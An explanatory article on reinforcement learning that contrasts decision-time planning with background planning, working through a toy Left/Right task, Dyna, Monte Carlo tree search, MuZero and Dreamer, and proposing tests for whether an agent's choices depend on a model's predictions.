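# Decision-Time Planning and Background Planning in Learned Agents

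## Policies, models and the two ways to use a model

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward, planning means using a model of the environment to work out what to do. A model is anything that predicts what will follow from an action. An agent can use its model in two ways. It can consult the model while it is choosing an action, as a chess program searches through possible continuations before it moves. Or it can practise on the model beforehand, store the results, and later act from them without consulting the model again. Researchers call the first decision-time planning and the second background planning. The two can produce exactly the same behaviour, but many accounts of planning seem to fit one much better than the other.

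### The parts of an agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. An agent acts in an environment step by step. The state is the situation the agent faces at a given step, such as a position on a chessboard or a place in a maze, or more loosely whatever information the agent has about its surroundings. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. Its only objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Many treatments discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. The example below leaves discounting out, so ten points later are worth ten points now.

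A policy turns a state into an action. If the agent sees only part of the state, the policy may use the whole history of what the agent has observed and done, which is how *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it. A policy can be a lookup table or a neural network, but Sutton and Barto also allow it to be an extensive computation such as a search. A chess program that examines millions of positions before each move has a policy, and so does one that looks up its move in a list. Having a policy therefore doesn't imply that an agent plans. A reactive policy is one that returns an action without predicting what the action will lead to. A frozen policy is one whose parameters no longer change because training is over.

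Reward measures what is good immediately; a value function estimates what is good in the long run. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, so a state that pays nothing itself can still have a high value because rich states regularly follow it. An action value is the same kind of estimate for taking a particular action in a state. In an environment without chance or discounting, the best achievable action values satisfy

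Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. When the episode ends there is nothing left to collect and the second term is zero. An agent with accurate action values need only pick the action with the largest number.

An action value predicts a sum of future rewards, but it contains no information about which states the agent will pass through or which of them will give rewards. A model provides that information by predicting the next state and reward from a given state and action. A model can give the probability of every outcome or just produce a random one. In Sutton and Barto's example of throwing twelve dice, a program that produces a random total is much easier to write than one that calculates the probability of every total, and both count as models. An agent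 can simulate a sequence of states and rewards, called a rollout, by feeding a model's predictions back into it. The word comes from backgammon, where it meant estimating a position's value by playing it out to the end many times with random dice. Model-based methods use a model during training or to choose actions, while model-free methods learn by trial and error without one.

Recent writing uses "world model" far more loosely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu counts as a world model any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, and notes that on some views even a policy implicitly contains one. If "model" is defined this broadly, the claim that planning needs a model is nearly empty,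 because almost any competent agent would have one. The claim is more substantive under the textbook definition, in which a model predicts the next state and reward that follow from an action.

### Background planning and decision-time planning

Sutton and Barto distinguish the two uses of a model by whether planning focuses on the current state. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to gradually improve a policy or value function across many states, without focusing on the current one. Well before the agent reaches a given state, planning has helped set the table entry or network weights that will determine its action there. The agent then chooses by looking up the stored values and comparing them.

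In decision-time planning, the agent starts planning when it encounters a new state, chooses one action for that state, and starts again at the next. It may look one step ahead or dozens. The values it computes concern only the current state and what might follow, and the agent typically discards them once it has acted. In many applications discarding them loses little, because there are so many states that the agent is unlikely to meet the same one again soon.

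Whether an agent plans while acting is a poor guide to whether it is using decision-time or background planning. Dyna, Sutton and Barto's main example of background planning, mixes simulated practice with real moves, so it plans while the agent is acting. This is still background planning because the practice covers states the agent has visited before, regardless of its current state. Some later wordings are therefore slightly misleading. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes using a model to enhance behaviour directly during interaction from using it to improve the agent when it is not interacting with the real environment. The second description fits Dyna only if "not interacting" is read loosely.

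Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to the textbook. In their account, a decision-time planner typically unrolls the model forward from the current state and computes local estimates that it then discards, while a background planner keeps improving a stored value estimator that it can query quickly when it has to act. Mixed cases are common, and they classify any algorithm that does some of its planning online, for the current state, as decision-time planning and everything else as background planning. Sutton and Barto treat the mixtures as natural. An agent can search from the current state and also keep the results, so that it is further along if it returns to that state.

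The choice between the two depends largely on how long the agent has to act. A chess program may have seconds or minutes to search before each move. An agent that must respond immediately does better to plan in the background, so that it has an answer ready.

### The Left/Right task

A very small environment can illustrate both uses of a model. An agent starts in state S and can go Left to A or Right to B. A leads only to X, with a reward of 10, and B leads only to Y, with a reward of 1. The episode ends at X or Y. All other rewards are zero, the environment is deterministic, and there is no discounting.

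| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Left | A | 0 | 10 |
| S | Right | B | 0 | 1 |
| A | Go on | X | 10 | 10 |
| B | Go on | Y | 1 | 1 |

The "next state" and "reward" columns together are a complete model of the task, and the last column is a complete set of action values. An agent may have either without the other.

Suppose first that the agent has the model and plans in the background. Sutton and Barto's simplest planning method draws a state and an action at random, gets the predicted reward r and next state s′ from the model, and moves the stored value towards the sum of that reward and the best stored value at the next state:

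Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α sets how far each update goes, and since nothing here is random it can be 1. All stored values start at 0. If the first draw is Left from S, the model returns reward 0 and next state A, whose stored value is still 0, so nothing changes. Then the method draws A, and the value of going on from A becomes 10. When Left from S comes up again, its value becomes 0 + 10 = 10. A draw of B sets the value there to 1, and then a draw of Right from S sets the value of Right to 1 as well. After these five updates the last column is correct, and the agent need not have been in S for any of them. In S, it compares 10 with 1 and goes Left, and it no longer needs the model to make that choice.

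Suppose the agent has the model and no stored values. In S, it simulates Left, which leads to A and then X, for a total of 0 + 10 = 10. It then simulates Right, which leads to B and then Y, for a total of 0 + 1 = 1. It goes Left and discards both totals.

An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell these agents apart, however often they run the task. Sutton and Barto make the same point with a rat in a maze, an example adapted from Niv, Joel and Dayan's 2006 paper on motivation. The rat turns left or right twice and reaches one of four boxes, with rewards of 0 and 4 on the left side and 2 and 3 on the right. If it has stored action values, it compares 4 with 3 at the first junction, turns left, and then turns right for the 4. If it has a model of the maze, it traces the four paths, finds the best one, and makes the same two turns. It could also make them without values, by storing only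 which way to turn at each junction.

Far-sighted behaviour does not show that an agent is planning with a model, either. In another of their examples, a program learns tic-tac-toe by adjusting a table of estimated winning chances, and learns to set traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent. It has no model of the opponent and does not search sequences of future moves. Its foresight comes from the table, which it learned over many past games.

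The tic-tac-toe player is also a borderline case. Its table stores values for positions, not moves, so it needs the rules of the game to work out which position each move would produce. Sutton and Barto class this one-step look as decision-time planning, though they call it an "almost degenerate" example. Similarly, in the Left/Right task, an agent that stores only "A is worth 10, B is worth 1" must still predict that Left leads to A. Only an agent that stores values for Left and Right themselves can choose without a model. From here on, "stored values" means values for actions.

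The match in behaviour depends on a tiny task, accurate stored values, an accurate model, and nothing changing after the agent has learned. In chess, no table could hold every position, and search usually improves on imperfect stored values. Even in chess, good play is weak evidence of whether an agent searches, because a better stored policy would also play better.

### What it means to use a model

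Many writers hold that a system plans only if it uses an internal model to predict the consequences of its actions. This is the necessary-condition view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality and use it to try out alternatives before acting, and to Edward Tolman, who reported in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. The survey goes further and holds that acting well requires predicting consequences first. Taken literally, that is too strong. With enough trial and error in the Left/Right task, an agent could learn the last column of the table and act as well as possible without ever predicting A or X. On the necessary-condition view, such an agent acts well but does not plan.

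The view sets a necessary but not sufficient condition. Having a model is not enough. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a weather emulator can be a world model with no planner in it. The condition depends on how the model is used, which makes it ambiguous, because background and decision-time planning both use a model to predict the consequences of actions.

Suppose three agents all go Left. The look-ahead agent simulates both paths each time it stands in S. The practised agent filled in its action values by simulation, as in the five updates above, and has since lost its model. The trial-and-error agent never had a model and filled in the same values by walking the real paths. On any reading of the condition, the look-ahead agent satisfies it and the trial-and-error agent does not. The practised agent satisfies it only if "uses" covers what happened while the values were being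 computed, and not just what happens when the agent chooses. Both answers are awkward. If the practised agent is planning when it goes Left, it differs in that respect from the trial-and-error agent, although the two have identical tables and use them identically. If it is not, then a choice produced by what the textbook calls planning, with a perfect model, involves no planning.

Common usage in the literature does not settle the reading. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes Craik's idea as running an internal surrogate ahead of reality before acting, which sounds like decision-time planning. But it also lists precomputing strategies among the uses of Craik's models, and names Dyna as the architecture that brought the idea into modern reinforcement learning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note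 that planning has many meanings in the field, covering the use of models both in training and at decision time. Their experiments use the decision-time meaning, and they state that their definition does not aim to capture background planning. They also do not require an explicit model, as long as the agent somehow predicts the consequences of its future actions. This is a separate disagreement about what counts as a model, and it matters most when researchers look for planning inside a trained network.

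The word "internal" raises another difficulty. The model was part of the system while the practised agent was training. A frozen policy copied out of that system and run on its own contains no model that anyone deliberately put there, although all of its parameters may have been learned using one. One can say that the training system planned and the policy only stores the results, or that the policy is the finished part of a single planning process that began before deployment.

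Which of the two uses does the necessary condition require? And when a planner has trained a policy that then acts without the model, does the policy itself plan, or does it only use the results of the earlier planning?

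## How reinforcement learning came to separate the two uses

Sutton and Barto contrasted "decision-time planning" and "background planning" by name in 2018, decades after both methods were in use. Chess programs had searched ahead before each move, and Sutton had built agents that practised on a learned model. In the intervening decades, researchers called both uses planning, sometimes in phrases that are now easy to misread.

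### Heuristic search

Heuristic search is the collective name for the classical planning methods of artificial intelligence. A program using it builds a large tree of possible continuations from its current state. Since it can rarely follow every line to the end, it applies an approximate value function to the states at the edge of the tree and works backwards, valuing each action as its reward plus the best value available after it. It then takes the action with the highest value in its current state and discards the computed values. In conventional versions, people design the value function and the search never changes it.

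Suppose the agent in the Left/Right task has a correct model but poor stored values, with A at 0 and B at 1. If it looks one step ahead, Left scores 0 + 0 = 0 and Right scores 0 + 1 = 1, so it goes Right and gets the smaller reward. If it looks two steps ahead, it reaches X and Y, finds 10 and 1, and goes Left. It then discards both totals, so the stored value of A is still 0, and the next time the agent is in S it must search two steps again or go Right. If it had saved the result, looking one step ahead would have been enough from then on.

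With a perfect model and imperfect values, deeper search usually gives better choices, though there are exceptions. If the search runs to the end of the episode, the stored values no longer matter. Discounting also reduces the effect of errors in those values. With a discount factor of γ, an error k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.95 a search 100 steps deep leaves about 0.6% of it. But deeper search takes longer. Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned its value function by playing against itself, then chose its moves with a form of heuristic search. Its model consisted of the probabilities of the dice and the assumption that the opponent would always pick the move TD-Gammon itself rated best. Tesauro found that it played better the deeper it searched, but with only a few seconds per move it could look only a few steps ahead, along selected lines.

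Sutton and Barto argue that heuristic search works because it spends computation on states that could come up next, not because it searches deeply. Any search tree can be broken up into one-step updates, and a program with a table of values gets exactly the same result as the deep search if it performs those updates from the bottom of the tree up. Heuristic search and background planning can therefore be the same operation applied to different states.

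### Dyna

Dyna grew out of dynamic programming, a standard technique for computing optimal behaviour from a complete model of a task. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), described a system that learns its model as it goes. On each pass through its main loop, the system decides whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical. For a real experience, it acts in the world from its current state. For a hypothetical one, it picks some state and uses the model to predict what would happen there. It applies the same learning rule to both. Sutton called the hypothetical part "relaxation planning". It consists of many shallow searches, each typically one step deep, that eventually give the same result as an arbitrarily deep one. The system never considers a sequence of actions as a whole. Sutton wrote that the resulting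 policy is "in a sense, a plan", but one that depends completely on the current input.

In the abstract of his 1990 paper, Sutton wrote that Dyna combines reinforcement learning with "execution-time planning", but in the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), he described execution as fully reactive, in that "no planning intervenes between perception and action". The two descriptions are compatible if "execution time" means the whole period in which the agent is running. A Dyna agent can plan at any point in that period, and it can interrupt its planning and resume it later, but when it has to act, it uses whatever policy it has at that moment. In modern terms, Dyna does background planning, and reading "execution-time" as "decision-time" would misclassify it.

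In *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1991) explained the purpose of the arrangement. The reactive part produces actions with minimal delay, while planning guarantees that those actions will eventually be optimal, however extensive a search the task requires. This guarantee depends on tables. For tasks too large for a table, Sutton wrote, the agent has to rely on supervised learning, whose abilities he considered a significant limitation.

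Dyna-Q is the version that became the textbook example. It stores one table of action values and one table for the model, and each step in the world goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action in its current state, usually the one with the highest stored value and occasionally a random one.
2. It updates the value of that state and action from the real reward and next state, using the rule from the Left/Right task, with the best next value now multiplied by γ.
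3. It records in the model that this action in this state led to this reward and this next state.
4. It repeats the following n times: draw a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, look up the recorded outcome, and apply the same update.

Removing steps 3 and 4 leaves Q-learning, a standard model-free method. The model assumes a deterministic environment and returns the last outcome the agent saw, so it is little more than an index of past experience, though it still meets the textbook definition of a model.

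Sutton and Barto tested Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 states. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and it got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.95. They varied n, the number of simulated updates after each real step, and averaged 30 runs for each value. Every agent took about 1,700 steps to reach the goal in the first episode. After that, the agent with no simulated updates needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal behaviour, the agent with n = 5 needed about five, and the agent with n = 50 needed three.

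The difference appears in the second episode. During the first, the agent finds no reward until its last move, so nearly all the simulated updates leave values at zero, and by the end only the step into the goal has a nonzero value. Without simulated updates, each further episode adds roughly one more step to the known route. With n = 50, the updates carry the goal's value backwards through the maze while the agent is still near the start, and by the end of the second episode that value has almost reached the start. Sutton had found the same pattern in his original experiments with an earlier version of Dyna, which had a separate policy and value function. With 100 hypothetical experiences for each real one, the system usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

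These results show that simulated practice reduces the real experience an agent needs. They don't show that it saves computation, since at n = 50 the agent makes 51 updates for every real step. The comparison also somewhat overstates Dyna's advantage. Sutton and Barto point out that the agent without planning does especially poorly because it learns from one step at a time, and that a method that learned from several steps at once would do better. Once their tables are filled in, the agents behave alike, as in the Left/Right task, so the evidence of planning is how quickly the tables became accurate.

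### Monte Carlo tree search and Dyna-2

Unlike heuristic search, rollout algorithms can work without a reasonable value function to apply at the edge of the tree. From the current state, the agent simulates each action many times, following a fixed policy afterward. It takes the action with the highest average total reward and discards the averages. If the averages are accurate, acting this way is at least as good as following the fixed policy, and usually better. Tesauro and Galperin tried rollouts in backgammon in 1997 and were surprised by how much the method improved their programs. In some applications, rollouts work well even when the fixed policy is random.

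Monte Carlo tree search, whose central ideas come from Coulom and from Kocsis and Szepesvári in 2006, adds a memory that builds up during a single decision. The program keeps a small tree of states near the current one, with a running average for each action in it, and repeats four steps until its time is up:

1. Selection. Starting from the current state, the program moves down the tree, favouring actions with good averages but sometimes trying others.
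2. Expansion. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it may add one or more new states there.
3. Simulation. It plays on from there to the end of the episode with a simple, fast policy.
4. Backup. It uses the result to update the averages of the actions it took inside the tree. It stores nothing about the states it passed through outside the tree.

Finally, it takes the action with the best average, or the one it has tried most often, which guards against a lucky outlier.

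A 2016 draft of the second edition of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* includes an example by David Silver with five simulations of a game that ends in a win or a loss. The tree starts with only the current position. The first simulation ends in a win. The second begins with the same move, so the program adds the position after that move to the tree. This simulation ends in a loss, and the move's record is 0 wins from 1. The third begins with a different move and wins. The fourth and fifth repeat the third simulation's first move, with one loss and one win, which makes that move's record 2 wins from 3. If time ran out here, the program would play that move by either criterion.

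Monte Carlo tree search is largely responsible for the rise of Go programs from weak amateur level in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015. In 2016 AlphaGo, which combined a variant of it with values that a neural network had learned from self-play, beat an 18-time world champion. Many programs keep the part of the tree below the move they have played and start the next search from there instead of discarding everything, so some values last for several moves.

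In 2008, Silver, Sutton and Müller combined lasting values with search in a system called Dyna-2, which has two memories. The permanent memory builds up slowly over many games, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, while the transient memory comes from games simulated from the current position, as in tree search. The program adds the two estimates when it compares moves, so the search only has to correct the permanent values for that position. Both memories generalise across positions by recognising small patterns of Go stones, whereas the usual tree search of the time treated every position separately. On a 9×9 board, Dyna-2 played at least as well as a standard form of tree search when it used only the transient memory, and clearly better when it used both.

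In Dyna-2, the permanent memory learns from real games and only the transient memory learns from simulated ones, so strictly it could be described as model-free learning plus decision-time planning. In Go, however, real and simulated games differ little, because a program that plays against itself is running the rules of the game, which are a perfect model. If self-play counts as using a model, the permanent memory can be a product of background planning.

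### How the two uses got their names

The distinction became firmer over successive editions of Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The first edition (1998) covered heuristic search last among the planning methods and described it as "planning as part of a policy computation", in contrast to methods that change the value function. But Sutton and Barto suggested that choosing actions might not be its most important aspect. A good search goes deeper along promising lines, and they wondered whether a learning agent could distribute its updates across states in the same way. They were therefore partly interested in heuristic search as a source of ideas for what they later called background planning.

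The 2016 draft drops that passage and adds a section called "Planning as Part of Action Selection" before heuristic search. The section distinguishes "two ways of thinking about planning" without naming either, and describes the output of planning for the current state as "not really a policy, but rather a single decision". By the published edition of 2018, Sutton and Barto had renamed the section "Planning at Decision Time" and introduced the terms "background planning" and "decision-time planning", though others may have used similar phrases earlier. An undated earlier draft of the chapter, *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, already describes the Dyna-Q agent as responding instantly to new information while "always planning in the background".

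The 2018 edition also drops the remark that the output is "not really a policy". The change may be only stylistic, but the remark was hard to reconcile with the book's definition of planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. Dyna easily fits this definition. Heuristic search, which most people would consider the clearest case of planning, fits only if a choice for one state counts as a policy. Sutton and Barto do count it, as a policy specific to the current state.

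Both editions list separate questions that apply to both kinds of planning: which states the agent should update, whether it should update them while selecting an action or only afterwards, and how long it should keep the results. Background and decision-time planning are the usual combinations of answers, but there are others. Prioritized sweeping, which two groups published independently in 1993, is a form of background planning that works backwards from any state whose value has just changed, instead of drawing states at random. In maze tasks this often finds the best route five to ten times faster.

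Real-time dynamic programming, which Barto, Bradtke and Singh introduced in 1995, is harder to classify. It uses a full model of possible successors to update the states the agent actually visits. Its updates centre on the current state, as in search, but the results stay in the table, as in Dyna. Sutton and Barto tried it on a simulated racetrack with 9,115 reachable states, of which only 599 lie on some optimal path. Ordinary dynamic programming, which swept through every state, needed 252,784 updates to converge, while the real-time method needed 127,600 and produced equally fast driving.

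### Later systems

Since about 2018, researchers have built both uses into agents with neural networks, which can learn a model from raw observations. PlaNet, which Hafner and colleagues released in 2018, learns a compact internal state from camera images and predicts how actions change it. To act, it samples many sequences of actions, predicts the reward of each inside the model, concentrates its sampling around the best ones, and repeats. It carries out only the first action of the resulting sequence, then plans again. It has no policy network. A year later, Hafner and other colleagues released Dreamer, which has the same kind of model but uses it to train a policy and a value function on imagined trajectories. Dreamer acts from the policy. The two systems show that the same kind of model can serve either use. Dreamer still needs part of its model when it acts, to turn the latest images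 into an internal state, but it does not simulate the future to compare actions.

MBPO (Janner et al., 2019) is close to Dyna with neural networks in place of tables. It starts short rollouts from states the agent has visited and trains a policy on them. MuZero (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) runs a Monte Carlo tree search before every move, using a learned model that predicts rewards, values and likely moves but not future observations. It then uses the search results to train the policy and value networks that guide later searches. Other researchers have since removed parts of this search to measure what each contributes. TD-MPC (Hansen et al., 2022) searches a few steps ahead and applies a learned value function at the end of each simulated sequence, much as a chess program evaluates the positions where its search stops.

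| System | Released | What the agent stores in training | How it chooses an action | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q | 1990 | Action values, partly from simulated updates | Looks up the highest value | Background |
| Dyna-2 | 2008 | Lasting values from many games | Adds temporary values from simulated games | Mixed |
| PlaNet | 2018 | A model only | Searches over action sequences | Decision-time |
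| MBPO | 2019 | A policy trained on short rollouts | Runs the policy | Background |
| Dreamer | 2019 | A policy and values trained on imagined trajectories | Runs the policy on the model's internal state | Background |
| MuZero | 2019 | A policy and values trained on search results | Tree search guided by both | Mixed |
| TD-MPC | 2022 | A model, a policy and values | Short search, with values at the end | Mixed |

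The mixed systems in the table combine the two uses in different ways. In MuZero, the same search chooses the move and produces the training targets. In TD-MPC, the search is short, and the stored values mainly make up for that. Under Alver and Precup's rule for mixed cases, all of them would count as decision-time planning.

The 2026 surveys do not agree on how to separate the two uses. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists uses of a model that are close to the textbook's pair, decision-time planning and background planning. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts prediction before action, an order that PlaNet follows at every step but Dreamer follows only during training.

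## The view that planning must happen when the action is chosen

On the strict reading of the necessary-condition view, a system plans only if its predictions help determine an action while it is choosing that action. The look-ahead agent in the Left/Right task therefore plans. The practised agent, which filled in its action values by simulation and then lost its model, does not, and neither does the trial-and-error agent. An unwelcome consequence is that a frozen policy doesn't plan even if a perfect planner computed every entry in it. But proponents of the strict reading have a good argument for accepting this consequence, and several definitions in the literature seem to support their view.

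### Definitions that place planning in the choice

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) broadly divides model-based methods into decision-time planning, which uses the model to select actions, and background planning, which uses it to update a policy. Bush and colleagues cite that paper, among others, for a fuller account of decision-time planning, in which an agent plans if it consults an explicit world model to select the actions with the best predicted long-term consequences.

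Hamrick and colleagues use "planning" more broadly than the strict reading does, for any use of a learned or given model to construct imagined trajectories or plans. Much of their paper is about how planning helps an agent during training. Their definition of decision-time planning matches what the strict reading requires, but they don't limit planning to that.

Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent without an explicit model could plan, so they needed a definition that doesn't mention one. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. To plan, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The look-ahead agent meets all three requirements. In S it considers going Left and then on, or Right and then on, predicts totals of 10 and 1, and goes Left because of those totals.

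The practised agent only compares two stored numbers. These action values are a kind of prediction, since they estimate future reward, and they influence what the agent does. On this view the agent is still not planning, because it never puts together a sequence of actions to evaluate. Without this requirement, any agent with action values might count as planning, including one that learned them entirely by trial and error.

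Mattar and Lengyel's 2022 neuroscience article "Planning in the brain" gives a similar but more loosely worded definition. It defines planning as choosing an action or a sequence of actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes", as Bush and colleagues quote it. This definition also makes planning part of choosing what to do. But an agent that goes Left because Left has a stored value of 10 has arguably chosen it for the desirability of its outcome, although the agent represents nothing about that outcome except how good it is. The definition supports the strict reading only if "outcomes" means the states and rewards themselves. Bush and colleagues read it that way and say it is very similar to their own.

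Mattar's later work may not fit the strict reading. An anonymous blog post, Neurobriefs' *Planning in the Brain* (2026), summarises a 2026 review by Mattar and Nathaniel Daw, who apparently treat simulating and then choosing as only one of several planning processes. If the summary is accurate, the 2022 definition is weak evidence that neuroscientists restrict the word "planning" to the moment of choice.

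### Deleting the model

The main argument for the strict reading is a removal test: take away an agent's model and see what happens to its next action.

| Agent | What one deletes | Effect on the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead agent | Its model | It has no basis for choosing |
| Dyna-Q after training | Its model table | None |
| Dyna-Q while still learning | Its model table | None, though later actions may differ because simulated practice has stopped |
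| MuZero | The part that predicts the next internal state and reward | It can still act from its policy network, but may choose differently |
| Dreamer | Its whole model | It can't act, because it can no longer turn images into an internal state |

The argument depends on the contrast between the look-ahead agent and the trained Dyna-Q agent. The pseudocode for Dyna-Q in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* shows why deleting the model has no effect. The line that picks an action reads only the table of action values, and the model is used only to record experience and carry out simulated updates. An explanation of why the look-ahead agent went Left has to mention that it predicted 10 for Left and 1 for Right. For the trained Dyna-Q agent, it is enough to say that the table contains a larger number for Left.

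The trial-and-error agent has the same table as the practised agent but never had a model, so explaining either agent's choice from that table does not require a model's prediction.

An opponent can object that this is only one kind of explanation. The practised agent's table contains a 10 because the agent simulated continuing from A and reached X, and deleting the model afterwards doesn't change where that value came from. The strict reader should grant this, and say that the earlier predictions explain why the agent has its policy, while only a current prediction could explain how it chooses given that policy. The dispute is then about which of these two facts the word "plans" should describe.

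One reason to classify an agent by how it chooses actions now is that this tells us more about what it can do next. Hamrick and colleagues write that decision-time methods often adapt quickly to new scenarios, while background methods share the drawbacks of model-free ones, such as brittleness in situations unlike those in training. If that is generally right, the strict reading correctly groups the practised agent with the trial-and-error agent. But they are describing common tendencies, with exceptions in both directions, so their observation can't settle the definition.

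The last two rows of the table show a problem with the test. Dreamer fails because it needs the model to read its camera images, not because it looks ahead when it acts. MuZero normally searches before it moves, but it can act without searching, as in the variants Hamrick and colleagues built to act directly from the policy network. So an agent may fail the test without planning when it acts, or pass even though it normally does.

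A better test changes what the model predicts for one action, keeps the agent's observation and stored values fixed, and checks whether the agent's choice changes. If the model now predicts that continuing from A yields 0, the look-ahead agent goes Right, while the trained Dyna-Q agent still goes Left.

MuZero should also respond to altered predictions. Its tree search tries actions with better estimates more often, and the share of simulations that start with a given action determines how likely MuZero is to play it. Lowering the predicted rewards after one move should therefore make that move less likely, even though MuZero could have moved without the prediction. Under the strict reading, the action depends on predicted consequences, and the altered-prediction test is closer to testing that. An agent can pass the test even if it could also act without predictions.

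### Looking one step ahead

Sutton and Barto count a one-step look as decision-time planning, though barely. To see how much of the work the model does, consider how an agent scores a path of k simulated steps:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Here r₁ to rₖ are the rewards the model predicts, γ is the discount factor, sₖ is the state the model predicts at the end of the path, and V(sₖ) is the stored value of that state, which accounts for later rewards.

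In the Left/Right task, an agent that stores 10 for A and 1 for B can look one step ahead and score Left as 0 + 10, using the model only to predict that Left leads to A. If it looks two steps ahead, it reaches X with a predicted reward of 10, and the stored values add nothing to the score.

There is a fair argument that the one-step agent isn't planning. In an environment without chance, the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state is just the action value. The agent could compute this sum once for every action, store the results, discard the model, and still make the same choices. It seems odd that storing these sums could turn a planner into a non-planner. Hamrick and colleagues tested a similar borderline case, a variant of MuZero that uses the model only one step deep to produce training targets. They compare this to having a table or network of action values, but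 they also say the variant isn't entirely model-free and treat it as a baseline with minimal planning.

However, the two agents differ slightly. If the model is corrected so that Left leads to B and Right leads to A, the one-step agent chooses Right the next time without any further learning, while the agent that stored its action values keeps choosing Left until something updates them. The strict reader can therefore say that the one-step agent plans one step deep and relies on stored values beyond that.

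Stating how far ahead an agent plans is more informative than a plain yes or no. The tic-tac-toe player described earlier set traps several moves in advance, but it looked only one move ahead, and the traps came from its table. Calling it a planner without giving the depth would wrongly suggest that its lookahead produced the traps. Bush and colleagues' requirements probably exclude it, since a single action is a sequence only in a trivial sense. Hamrick and colleagues' definition of decision-time planning includes it, because the player uses a model to select its move.

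### A model that never changes the choice

Suppose a robot runs a detailed simulation of its route and shows it to an operator on a screen, while a separate reactive policy controls the wheels. The robot predicts the consequences of its actions at the moment of choice, but changing the predictions would change only the picture on the screen. On the strict reading, the robot isn't planning its movements, however good its simulation is. Bush and colleagues' requirement that plans influence the agent excludes this case, and so does Hamrick and colleagues' phrase "to select actions". On the same reading, a program that picks a move and then simulates it to produce a justification isn't planning the move either.

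A case is harder to classify when a simulation is connected to the choice but always supports what the agent would have done anyway. A chess program might have a stored policy that suggests a move and a search that confirms it. Deleting the search would not change that move, but if the search had found that the move loses the queen, the program would have played something else. Because the search checked the suggestion, the strict reader should count this as planning.

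This kind of agreement should become more common as a system like MuZero learns, because it trains its policy network on the results of its searches. A well-trained MuZero could search before every move and rarely choose a different move from the one its policy network favored. Search would then be adding little to its play, but MuZero would still be planning.

A model can also run as part of the choice procedure without being able to affect the choice. If MuZero had a budget of one simulation per move, it would pick that simulation's first action before the model had predicted anything about the future. That action would be the only one with a visit, so MuZero would play it whatever the model predicted. The strict reader wouldn't count this as planning, even though the program would be running its usual planning algorithm. Someone who wants to claim that a system plans should therefore be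 able to describe a prediction that the model could have made and that would have led to a different action, rather than just point to a search procedure in the code.

### Predictions without a separate model

Every planning agent described so far had an identifiable model. Bush and colleagues require only that an agent "somehow" predicts and evaluates the consequences of its actions. In their appendix, they sort planning systems by how much people designed by hand. AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, has the rules of the game and a handcrafted search. MuZero has a learned model and a handcrafted search, and Thinker learns both the model and the search. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has neither an explicit model nor an explicit search. It is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player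 pushes boxes onto targets and a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Such an agent has nothing to delete, so the removal test doesn't apply. The altered-prediction test still applies if researchers can find the predictions inside the network. Bush and colleagues report that they found representations of where the agent and the boxes would go, and that they could often redirect the agent by changing those representations.

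These representations don't quite fit the researchers' own definition of a plan. They also tested whether the network stored a list of upcoming actions, such as left, left, up, right, and found little sign of one. They describe something more like a map of the board with arrows on it. The arrows show the direction from which the agent will next enter a square, or the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The map usually doesn't show which of the marked paths the agent will follow first. If this counts as a plan, a plan doesn't have to be an ordered sequence of actions. A better requirement would be that the agent represents several future steps and their effects, in whatever form.

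In neuroscience, too, some researchers think that planning may not involve simulating one path after another. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes a network that infers the steps to a desired state directly, a process called recognition. The network can do this quickly in familiar environments because the connections between its neurons already encode the environment's structure. The theory also allows for explicit search and suggests that the two coexist. Recognition is compatible with the strict reading, which concerns when the agent predicts consequences and what it does with the predictions, not whether it works through the consequences one at a time.

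The word "somehow" could let in almost anything. Every neural network does some computation between receiving an observation and producing an action, and a well-trained one will usually produce actions with good consequences, so a large reactive network and a planning network may behave the same way. On the strict reading, the planning network differs in that it represents what will happen if it acts in a certain way, and changing that representation changes the action. Researchers who claim that a network plans without a separate model therefore need evidence of both, and good play isn't evidence of either.

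### A plan made once and followed for many steps

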